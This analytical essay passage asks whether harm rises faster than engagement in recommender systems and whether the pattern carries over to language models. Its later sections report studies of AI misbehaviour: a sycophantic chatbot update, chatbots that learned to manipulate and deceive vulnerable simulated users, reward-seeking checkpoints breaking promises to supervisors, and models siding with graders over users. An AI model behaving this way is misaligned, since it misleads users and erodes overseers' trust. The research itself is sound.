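Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, used a model rather than an experiment to calculate a trade-off at several settings. He studied Reddit's largest politics community, where people post and discuss news articles. Reddit had published its ranking code, so he could reconstruct each post's score and find moments when one post narrowly overtook another. Posts with nearly equal scores should be similar in other respects, so a sudden jump in comments must come from the change in position. Moving from second place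 to first raised the number of new comments by 43.6%.

Moehring combined these estimates with records of who commented on what, and modelled how each user chooses articles to comment on. He then simulated other rankings. One maximised comments, one maximised comments on articles from credible publishers, and others balanced the two. Compared with the ranking that maximised all comments, the one that maximised comments on credible publishers' articles had 5.0% fewer comments. A balanced ranking had 2.0% fewer, and it raised credible publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points, over half of the total improvement available.

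The table reverses the comparison to show what is lost as engagement rises. It starts from the most credible ranking and moves towards the one with the most comments.

| Step | Engagement gained | Credible share lost (points) | Points lost per 1% of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible to balanced | 3.0% | less than 6.8 | less than 2.3 |
| Balanced to most comments | 2.0% | 6.8 | 3.4 |

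The second step reduces the share of credible news at least 1.5 times as much per comment gained as the first step does. If that reduction is a harm, it follows the pattern in premise 3.

However, the method nearly guarantees it. Let E be total engagement and C be engagement with credible publishers, and suppose a ranking maximises E + λC, where λ is the weight on credibility. Ranking A uses a weight of λ₁ and ranking B uses a higher weight, λ₂. Because each does best by its own standard:

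E(A) + λ₁C(A) ≥ E(B) + λ₁C(B)

E(B) + λ₂C(B) ≥ E(A) + λ₂C(A)

Rearranging these, and assuming that B has more credible engagement than A:

λ₁ ≤ (E(A) − E(B)) / (C(B) − C(A)) ≤ λ₂

The engagement lost per unit of credible engagement gained therefore lies between the two weights. As a platform lowers the weight on credibility, each further unit of engagement means losing at least as much credibility as the last, because the system first makes the changes that lose the least credibility per unit of engagement gained. The proof applies to amounts of engagement rather than shares averaged over users, but the same reasoning probably explains most of the bend in the table.

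The result applies to any platform that trades engagement against a measured harm as efficiently as possible, which X may not have been doing when Stray's team changed its feed. The result gives premise 3 weak general support, since "at least as much" allows a linear relationship.

Moehring's other comparison is between one ranking for everybody and a personalised one, both designed to maximise comments. Personalisation raised engagement by about 2%, about the same as removing credibility as a goal of the balanced ranking, but it hardly changed the average credibility of what people engaged with. Similar gains in engagement came with very different changes in credibility, so the amount of engagement alone can't determine the amount of harm.

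The effects also differed between users. Under the personalised ranking, people who usually commented on credible sources continued to do so, but those who preferred less credible sources saw and engaged with even more of them. This second group also had the largest increases in the share of their comments that were negative. Harm therefore fell disproportionately on a few people, whether or not average harm accelerated as optimisation strengthened.

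### Two experiments on advertising

The best dose-response curve from a large platform is for advertisements. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) measured how the number and quality of Google's search ads changed people's later behaviour. People who saw more ads, or worse ones, learned to ignore them, an effect known as ads blindness. A short test misses most of this effect and makes extra ads look more profitable than they are. Because of these findings, Google halved the number of ads in mobile searches.

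*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports an experiment in which Pandora divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and gave each group a different number of ads for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many per hour as the group with the fewest. Listening time fell linearly as ads increased, with no sign of a threshold beyond which listeners left in large numbers.

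But if the company earns the same amount for every ad heard, even this harm would accelerate when measured against revenue. Each added ad per hour reduces listening by the same amount but adds less revenue than the one before, because there are fewer listening hours in which to play ads.

We can't infer the shape of the curve for engagement ranking from Pandora's result. Ads interrupt what the user came for, whereas ranking selects posts the company expects the user to respond to. Lost listening also measures annoyance, not misinformation or distress. But the experiment shows that a company can measure a dose-response curve precisely when it wants to. It also shows that this can take a long time, because after 21 months listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

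## What short experiments on average users leave out

Most experiments on engagement ranking follow ordinary users for a few weeks or months, and most find small average effects on attitudes and wellbeing. A small average effect is only partly reassuring, because a few people could still be badly affected. These experiments also can't detect changes in what people post, and many end before the recommender has finished adapting to how users respond.

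### Harm to a small group

If untrustworthy news sources raised false beliefs by 0.5 standard deviations in 2.5% of users and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.0125 standard deviations. An experiment with 16,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.044 standard deviations, so it would most likely fail to detect one of 0.0125.

Exposure to untrustworthy sources is very uneven. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues measured it for all active adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the United States in 2020. The median user got 1.1% of their Facebook content and 0.1% of their Instagram content from these sources. But 23% of Facebook users, or about 53 million accounts, received nearly 80% of all the content from these sources. On average, each received about 13 times as much of it as a user in the other 77%. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026),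 at least 14% of what the most exposed 2.5% saw on Facebook came from these sources.

The researchers then removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months around the 2020 election. This cut exposure through the feed by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes, which included belief in false claims, polarisation and trust in the media, changed measurably on either platform. Nor did an effect appear among the volunteers who had seen the most of this content beforehand, so the average was probably not masking an effect on heavy consumers.

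The estimates for heavy consumers are less precise, though. A random sample of 16,000 people from one platform would include about 3,700 of the most exposed 23%, and only 400 of the top 2.5%. Comparisons within those groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.09 standard deviations in the larger group and 0.28 in the smaller. The experiment is therefore good evidence against very large effects on the heaviest consumers, but not against moderate ones.

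The experiment also did not reduce their exposure to almost nothing. It removed about three of the 250 posts the average Facebook participant saw each day. If someone in the top 2.5% also saw 250 posts, at least 35 would have come from untrustworthy sources, and a 70% cut would have left about ten. That is nearly twice what the average participant with an unaltered feed saw (5.6). If the first few such posts a day do most of the damage, the experiment would have missed that damage.

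Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, adds that the study could count only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had flagged. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged content. In addition, Meta's emergency election measures had already reduced misinformation in everyone's feed.

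Even if untrustworthy sources misled their heaviest consumers, ranking might not be the cause. Most of the exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshared posts. Ranking could still have contributed indirectly, since people on X kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

### Heavy use and young people

Parents and regulators worry less about heavy users' political attitudes than about some users, especially teenagers, being unable to stop scrolling, sleeping badly and becoming unhappy. A small average effect would matter because, as with severe posts in the bell-curve model, it could push many more people past a clinical threshold.

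The evidence on harm to a minority of users is weak. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) reports no clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents, but that leaves open serious harm to a minority, which is what many critics allege. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in teen social media addiction*, Scripps News, 2026), ending a trial in which American states had accused it of designing addictive products for children (*Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, ABC News, 2026). But companies settle lawsuits for many reasons, and the settlement doesn't show how many children the products harmed.

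Most research in this area concerns total social media use rather than the ranking of feeds. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to prevent under-16s from having accounts, and the Stanford Social Media Lab is helping the government evaluate the effects. The ban takes away contact with friends and sports teams along with the ranked feed, so a change in teenagers' wellbeing could come from either. When the ban began, only one in four young people planned to stop using social media. If a quarter did stop and the rest carried on as before, the average effect across all teenagers would be a quarter of the effect on those who stopped.

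In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) also studied total use, combining two large surveys of Americans, repeated over time, with records of their online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is reassuring about misinformation for the average user, but the study didn't test whether a different ranking would have left users better or worse informed.

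To separate the effects of time spent and ranking, researchers could recruit teenagers who use an app for four hours a day and randomly vary two things: whether the feed is ranked, and whether the app locks after two hours. If the limit reduced distress by the same amount with either feed, and the feed made no difference, the problem would be time spent. If the unranked feed reduced distress even among those with the limit, the choice of posts would matter too. Without the limit, the experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations, because ranking also makes people stay longer.

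### What people choose to post

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the formula it had introduced that January. Hagey and Horwitz report that he said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care had trouble finding an audience. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook researchers that the new formula had led the party to shift its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

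These sources had an interest in complaining. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. Other events could also have made posts nastier. For example, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism, and the conflict could explain the increase. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India, so the Polish team's experience was probably not unusual.

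An experiment that randomises individual users can't detect this effect, because both groups see posts by the same people. Suppose the Polish party's posts are typical, and Facebook's new formula adds 5 percentage points to the share of negative posts in a user's feed, whatever posts are available. The table shows the share in each case.

| | User has the old formula | User has the new formula |
|---|---|---|
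| Parties write for the old formula | 50% | 55% |
| Parties write for the new formula | 80% | 85% |

The full change is 35 points, from 50% to 85%. A test on 1% of users before the launch would compare 50% with 55%, because parties wouldn't rewrite their posts to suit so few users. A holdout after the launch would compare 80% with 85%. Each test would measure only 5 of the 35 points.

In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games company Roblox, worry that the same problem makes good changes look useless in small tests. In one case, a new thumbnail format showed no significant benefit in tests but improved key metrics after launch, possibly because creators had updated their thumbnails to suit it. They give no figures, but the case suggests that adaptation can improve a product as well as make it worse. They suggest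 increasing the share of users with the new version in stages, up to half, and checking whether the measured effect grows.

Tests that switch ranking off have this problem too. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of an unnamed social media company recalls an internal report that claimed to prove ranking was good, because a few users who lost it for some weeks were worse off by the company's measures. But when feeds are ranked, producers can post huge amounts of mediocre material and let the algorithm pick out the best. Users who lose ranking get all of it, including much that producers might never have posted if the feed had always been chronological.

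Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model how producers respond to engagement ranking. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as sensational wording. In their simplest example:

value to the user = quality − tricks / t + α

engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of a post that took no effort, and γ is less than 1 because tricks take less effort than quality. The user skips any post with a negative value. A creator gains 1 when a post is shown, so creators compete for the highest engagement. The table uses made-up values of t = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, and shows how a creator can reach each level of engagement with the least effort without making the user skip the post.

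| Tricks | Quality | Engagement | Cost to the creator | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

Creators start with tricks and add quality only when users would otherwise leave. If the platform picked posts at random, creators would gain nothing from either kind of effort, and the user would get a value of 1. Competition for engagement drives the value below 1, so this user would be better off with random recommendations. Applying the same formula to a fixed set of posts wouldn't reveal this loss, because it comes from what creators decide to make.

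In this example the user loses half a unit of value for each of the first two units of engagement and nothing after that, because users skip anything worse. So the model supports premise 2, that ranking can make outcomes worse, but not premise 3, that harm rises faster than engagement. In the model, a policy that makes tricks harder to use can also lower the average quality of what people see, because creators then use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for them.

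Immorlica and colleagues used survey data from Twitter users to test one prediction, that tricks and quality go together. Angrier tweets got slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. This is weak support for the prediction, because the test treats likes as a measure of quality, and people may like a tweet because it is angry.

Targets other than engagement can also give creators bad incentives. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents a model in which a feed that maximises relevance to viewers gives creators no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses. Setting a minimum quality for recommendation partly fixes this, though the best creators then do just enough to reach it.

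Producers can also weaken a measure without any change in the ranking. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a language model that ranked web documents. In each of 20 rounds, the simulation identified the features that set top-ranked documents apart, and a second language model rewrote some of the other documents to match. By the end, the correlation between those features and quality had fallen in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.07. The researchers repeated the simulation in three of the areas with randomly chosen features, and the fall was smaller. But average quality stayed about the same in several areas and rose in one, so a measure can become less informative without the content getting worse.

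*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that these effects on supply can reconcile small effects on individual users with serious risks to public information. The argument is sound in that small effects in user-level experiments don't rule out a large effect on supply, but they aren't evidence for one.

Platforms could measure the effect on supply by changing the ranking for whole countries or language communities, chosen at random, and tracking new posts for a year. Testing three optimisation strengths would also show whether supply effects accelerate as optimisation gets stronger. They might, because changing an editorial strategy takes staff and money, so publishers might ignore a small reward for outrage but reorganise their newsrooms for a larger one. Harm would then jump once the reward was large enough.

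### When the recommender learns from the experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a week-long campaign to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users, stopping for each user once a clip appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About two thirds of the sample opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. at least once that week.

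The campaign backfired. Users with the boosted clips had 14.75% higher late-night use and 2.18% higher total use. After the platform stopped boosting the clips, their late-night use stayed between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for the next eight weeks. If normal late-night use was about the same each week, at least two-thirds of the extra viewing came after the campaign, and a one-week test would have missed it.

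Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched, and that it changed their feeds once the clips revealed this interest. In support of this, topics that celebrity fans already tended to watch gained a larger share of recommendations. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted feed didn't include, hardly changed.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers inferred the learning from its results. Only 18% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. If the clips caused the whole effect, one clip would have had to nearly double a recipient's late-night use that week, which is hard to believe. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations also rose by only 0.6% over the following eight weeks, while games' share rose by 3.9%. The study didn't measure sleep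 or wellbeing, although more viewing at three in the morning is probably bad for many people.

Experiments can also understate an effect because platforms train their models on data from all users. The control group's recommendations may then shift in the same direction as the treatment group's, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

Feedback could make viewing accelerate as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose each extra minute of viewing teaches the recommender enough to add another g minutes later, and each of those adds g more. The total is:

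1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If stronger optimisation raises g from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, the total rises from 1.25 minutes to 2 and then to 5. But engagement grows through the same loop, so if each minute does the same harm, harm per unit of engagement stays constant and premise 3 is still false. Premise 3 holds only if later minutes do more harm than earlier ones, for instance because they cut into sleep.

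The effects in China also shrank over time. The increase in late-night use fell from about 14% in the campaign week to 3.6% in the eighth week after it, and the increase in total use was no longer detectable after six weeks. The effects of Spotify's podcast suggestions faded too, and YouTube's sidebar dropped most far-right videos soon after automated accounts stopped watching them. Feedback can lead a recommender to show less of something as well as more, so a longer experiment won't necessarily show more harm.

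### Stronger ranking with better safeguards

Following one platform for many years would give producers time to adapt and recommenders time to learn. But harm can fall over that period even as optimisation gets stronger, because companies change their safeguards as well as their models. Facebook, for example, stopped counting angry reactions. Companies also add survey signals and long-term measures, such as the one that led Google to show fewer mobile ads. Better models can improve safeguards too. A model that more accurately predicts which posts users will reply to may also more accurately predict which ones they will report, and language models can recognise hostile posts that older software missed.

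This makes it very hard to learn about premise 3 by comparing years. The table gives made-up figures for two platforms, with optimisation strength measured as the engagement gain over a fixed baseline.

| | Engagement gain | Harm without safeguards | Share that safeguards prevent | Harm that reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A, 2018 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Platform A, 2021 | 20 | 30 | 70% | 9 |
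| Platform A, 2024 | 30 | 60 | 85% | 9 |
| Platform B, 2018 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Platform B, 2021 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Platform B, 2024 | 30 | 30 | 0% | 30 |

On platform A, stronger optimisation does disproportionate harm, but the platform's safeguards also improve and hide the effect, so a researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that stronger ranking is harmless. On platform B, harm without safeguards rises in proportion to engagement, but the harm users experience appears to accelerate because the company drops its safeguards after 2021. A regulator would reasonably care most about the last column, since it shows what happens to users. Premise 3, however, is about the column for harm without safeguards, which outsiders almost never see.

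More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because companies tend to add safeguards when a problem has become serious or public. The years with the strongest optimisation may therefore also have the most safeguards.

Safeguards can also disappear, sometimes along with the means of measuring harm. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to misinformation could increase considerably as a result. Their measure depended on the fact-checkers' verdicts, so nobody can now repeat it on the same basis. A researcher who kept using the old list of untrustworthy sources would count every new offender as trustworthy, and might report a fall in misinformation while it was rising.

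Changes over the next few years will be particularly hard to interpret because Meta has to introduce the child-safety measures from its settlement while also working on merging language models with its recommenders. If American teenagers' wellbeing improves in 2027, the safety measures may have worked, the new models may suit them better, or the cause may be unrelated to Meta.

A company could separate the two influences by randomly assigning users to four groups, with the old or the new model and the old or the new safeguards. Using platform A's figures for 2018 and 2021, and assuming that the newer safeguards prevent 70% of harm under either model, the results would be:

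| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old safeguards | 10 | 30 |
| New safeguards | 3 | 9 |

Comparing 2018 with 2021 would show harm falling from 10 to 9. Within either row, the new model triples harm while the engagement gain only doubles. The experiment would need a third model to trace the curve, and it would still miss any change in what people post. Withholding new safeguards also raises the ethical problem that TikTok faced.

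## What this evidence can tell us about more capable AI systems

Premise 4 is that more capable AI systems will show the same pattern as recommenders, with harm rising faster than whatever the system optimises. The recommender evidence can't establish this, because it leaves premise 3 unsettled even for recommenders. But it can suggest where to look for problems in other systems that companies train to score well on a proxy. The obvious comparison is with language models, including chatbots and the agents that use tools such as a code editor to carry out long tasks.

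### What the two kinds of system share

Developers usually follow a language model's initial training with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a reward model, users' thumbs-up ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Like clicks and replies, these signals are easy to record but only partly reflect what people want. A program can pass its tests without working properly, and a user can like a wrong answer.

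Both kinds of system also change the people they learn from. Maier and colleagues call this "performativity", give recommenders as the standard example, and expect the effect to grow as AI systems gain influence. For instance, users of a chatbot that always agrees with them might learn to give bad ratings to one that doesn't.

Commercial pressure also applies to more capable AI systems. El and Zou (2025) point out in *Moloch's Bargain* that the public usually bears the harm from a deceptive advertisement or a false post, while the company responsible pays only if a court finds it liable.

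The problem of harms that the metric leaves out also applies to more capable AI systems. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional harm can build up over weeks of conversation even when no single reply is objectionable, so tests that examine one reply at a time will miss it. TikTok had a similar problem with repetitive videos that didn't break its rules. The paper also cites an analysis of chats by people who had bad experiences with chatbots, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were flattering or overly agreeable. Because the analysis covered only people who had come to harm, it can't show how often flattery leads to harm.

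The slow correction of harms in recommender systems is only partly a guide to more capable AI systems. Facebook took years to stop rewarding angry reactions, but once it decided to, it only had to change a number in its ranking formula. A company can withdraw a bad chatbot just as quickly if it still has the previous version. Removing one behaviour from a trained model while keeping everything else is harder, because no single parameter controls that behaviour.

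### Where the analogy breaks down

A recommender can only show what people have already posted. Picking the top tweet from the 500 million written in a day amounts to about 27 bits of selection, close to the most any ranking of those tweets could achieve. A language model composes its output. If it had one free yes-or-no choice for each word of a 400-word answer, it could write 2⁴⁰⁰ different answers, and always giving the same one would be a shift of 400 bits.

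In the bell-curve model, the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of options, so the best of 2⁴⁰⁰ answers would score only a little under four times as far above average as the best of 500 million posts. But that score would be more than 20 standard deviations above average, and evidence from recommenders can't show how a proxy relates to its goal at scores that extreme. Training may never push a model that far. If it does, the larger space of answers should make overoptimisation worse, especially where errors have heavy tails.

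The contrast is weaker if we count the people who write posts as part of the recommender. Political parties rewrote their posts to suit Facebook's formula, so writing and ranking together amounted to a slow search for new content that scored well. Training a language model on approval combines writing and ranking in a single process. A training run also has nobody who can push back against what it rewards, as BuzzFeed's staff could by complaining about the posts the formula favoured.

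Planning should also worsen the harms of optimisation. Most deployed recommenders score a post by the immediate response to it, whereas an agent that works on a task for hours has to plan, and it may reach a high score through a long series of actions that no tester thought of. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation would even favour resistance to human control, because controls rule out some high-scoring courses of action. X's ranking model cannot resist control because it only produces a list of probabilities.

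A capable language model may also represent its evaluator. Its training data include much about how developers train and test such models, and it can use this information to predict what will earn a high score. A recommender's inputs describe users and posts, not the engineers who set the weights.

Other differences should make overoptimisation milder. A language model can distinguish a friendly reply from an angry one, which X's formula can't do however accurate its predictions get, and developers can tell the model in plain words which they want. The proxy can also improve along with the system, as Gao and colleagues found when larger reward models suffered less from overoptimisation. Developers can also test a model on thousands of invented situations before release. The effects of a new ranking formula depend on how real people respond, so a platform has to expose at least some users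 to it to learn what those effects are.

Understanding the goal helps only if training makes the model act on that understanding. In El and Zou's experiments, most models made more false claims after training, even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

A more general system may also have less relevant feedback for each task. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their model, the improvement over an untrained baseline can't exceed

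σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, M is the number of preference comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are candidates for a given request. A low p means that a comparison made for one request is seldom useful for another. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.6σ if p is one in a thousand and 2.0σ if p is one in a hundred thousand. A model that takes on a wider range of tasks without a matching increase in feedback would therefore reach the limit of safe improvement sooner.

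### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

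The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its automated tests gave generally good results, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

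This looks a lot like what happened with Facebook's "meaningful social interactions". In both cases a company rewarded a type of feedback that seemed closer to what people valued, and its main metrics initially supported the change. OpenAI recovered much faster, probably because anyone could see the flattery in a single reply and post a screenshot. A harm that took weeks to build up would have been harder to spot.

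The episode is good evidence that user approval can be a bad proxy to optimise a chatbot for. It is only weak evidence about premise 3, because OpenAI's account compares just two versions, and the update changed the target and perhaps also the strength of optimisation. OpenAI could trace a curve by training versions with the ratings at zero, a quarter, half and full weight, then measuring flattery and approval in each.

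### Training models to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues found a related problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, a chatbot could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

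These models are now old, and simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. The result about the 2% concerns who is harmed, not whether harm accelerates as optimisation gets stronger. It still matters for testing, because a random sample of 50 users would include nobody from the vulnerable group 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and the chatbot would then look safe.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who compared two texts at a time and said which they preferred and why. One training method used only the winning texts, and the other also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false claims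 and other problems.

The table compares gains with harms from the same training run. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Model and task | Training | Gain (points) | Texts with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | Winning texts | +5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, social media | Plus comments | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
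| Llama, social media | Winning texts | +2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Llama, social media | Plus comments | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, sales | Winning texts | +0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Llama, sales | Winning texts | +6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Llama, sales | Plus comments | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | Plus comments | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |

El and Zou's summary compares a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, and they call the increases in harm disproportionate. But the first figure is in percentage points, while the second is a relative increase from a base of 1.66%. Disinformation rose by 3.1 points, less than half the 7.5-point rise in engagement. The summary also combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% increase in misrepresentation, but the training that gave Llama that sales gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7% in relative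 terms.

The experiment tested each method at only one strength, so it doesn't test whether harm rises faster or slower as optimisation gets stronger. If we treat Qwen's two social media runs as weaker and stronger optimisation, disinformation rose by 0.42 points per point of gain over the first 5.4 points and by 0.40 per point over the next 2.1, which is almost a straight line. The ratio was not consistent in the other results. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by half with hardly any gain, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

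The setup made false claims unusually rewarding because the simulated buyers saw only the competing texts, not the facts behind them. One trained model, for example, invented a silicone case for a watch. Real buyers can return a product or leave a bad review, which would reduce the reward for this kind of lie. But the gains did extend to human readers, who chose a trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

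### A chatbot at several strengths

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to a dose-response experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that makes the model seek a personal relationship with the user, then randomly assigned people to chatbots with different amounts of this pattern added or subtracted. About 3,500 people took part across the trials, some for a month.

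Appeal and attachment were highest for moderately relationship-seeking chatbots and lower for the most relationship-seeking ones. This relationship is nonlinear, but not in the way premise 3 predicts. A month of regular use had no discernible benefit for users' psychological or social health, although there were signs that they still wanted to use the chatbot.

The dose in this study is the strength of a trait, not the strength of optimisation. A company that optimised for appeal would raise the trait to the moderate level and stop there, because going further would make the product less popular. Users would get the version that produces the most attachment, but harm wouldn't keep growing as the company optimised harder.

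The flat-top argument about Facebook's weights also doesn't apply here, because it only works if harm is still rising where engagement levels off. If appeal and attachment peak at about the same level of the trait, a small reduction from that level would hardly change either. Attachment isn't always a harm, though it is harder to defend when people gain nothing measurable from it.

### Reward-seeking during training

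A model trained with reinforcement learning may come to aim at whatever the grader rewards rather than the task the grader is supposed to measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

To separate reward-seeking from other motives, researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A reward-seeking model should change its style to match the grader's supposed preference.

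Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. The checkpoints differed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. This counts against the simpler explanation that later checkpoints just learned the documents better.

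A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then faced a task it couldn't finish without that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
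| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the fact that leaders treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, but the model still broke its promise. This gives less reason to hope that a more capable system will be safer because it understands the intended goal better. In another transcript, the model favoured users because, according to its reasoning, graders would reward that choice, which weakens the case for testing in advance.

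The coding experiment varied the amount of training in steps. The rise was nearly steady on two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two. The honesty experiment compared only two checkpoints. Neither experiment can show disproportionate growth in the sense of premise 3, because Højmark and colleagues plotted reward-seeking against the stage of training, not the reward gained.

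A trait can spread unevenly over the course of training while still rising at a constant rate relative to the average score. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs have some trait, and each round of training doubles the odds of it. The share grows to 4% after two rounds, 14% after four and 39% after six, which looks like acceleration. Growth then slows, with the share reaching 72% after eight rounds and 91% after ten. But if outputs with the trait always score one point higher than the rest, and nothing else changes, each extra percentage point in the share raises the average score by 0.01 points throughout.

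*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a theory of this kind, borrowed from evolutionary biology. The Price equation divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

change in average trait = selection + transmission

Selection is positive when outputs with more of a trait earn more reward than others. Transmission covers changes in the trait that don't come from selection. The study tracked three features of a model's internal activity while the model learned to solve school maths problems. The direction each feature moved was related to its initial correlation with reward. The features levelled off early, while accuracy kept improving. If one feature had been harmful, the extra harm per unit of improvement would have fallen as training went on, which is the opposite of premise 3. However, the study measured internal features in a maths exercise, not harm to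 people.

The finding about o3 may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's project during a training course, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but we can't assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

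Variety in training might help explain the difference. A toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This should make hypotheses like this one easier to test.

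A made-up example shows why variety in training tasks might matter. In each type of task, a model can succeed through a trick that works only on that type or by working out what the grader rewards, which works on every type. This general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than each trick. Training provides a fixed total of 10 units of reinforcement, and each unit multiplies a strategy's weight by about 2.7. The general strategy benefits from all 10 units, while each trick benefits only from those spent on its own type of task.

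| Types of task | Units for each trick | Units for the general strategy | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 13% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 89% |

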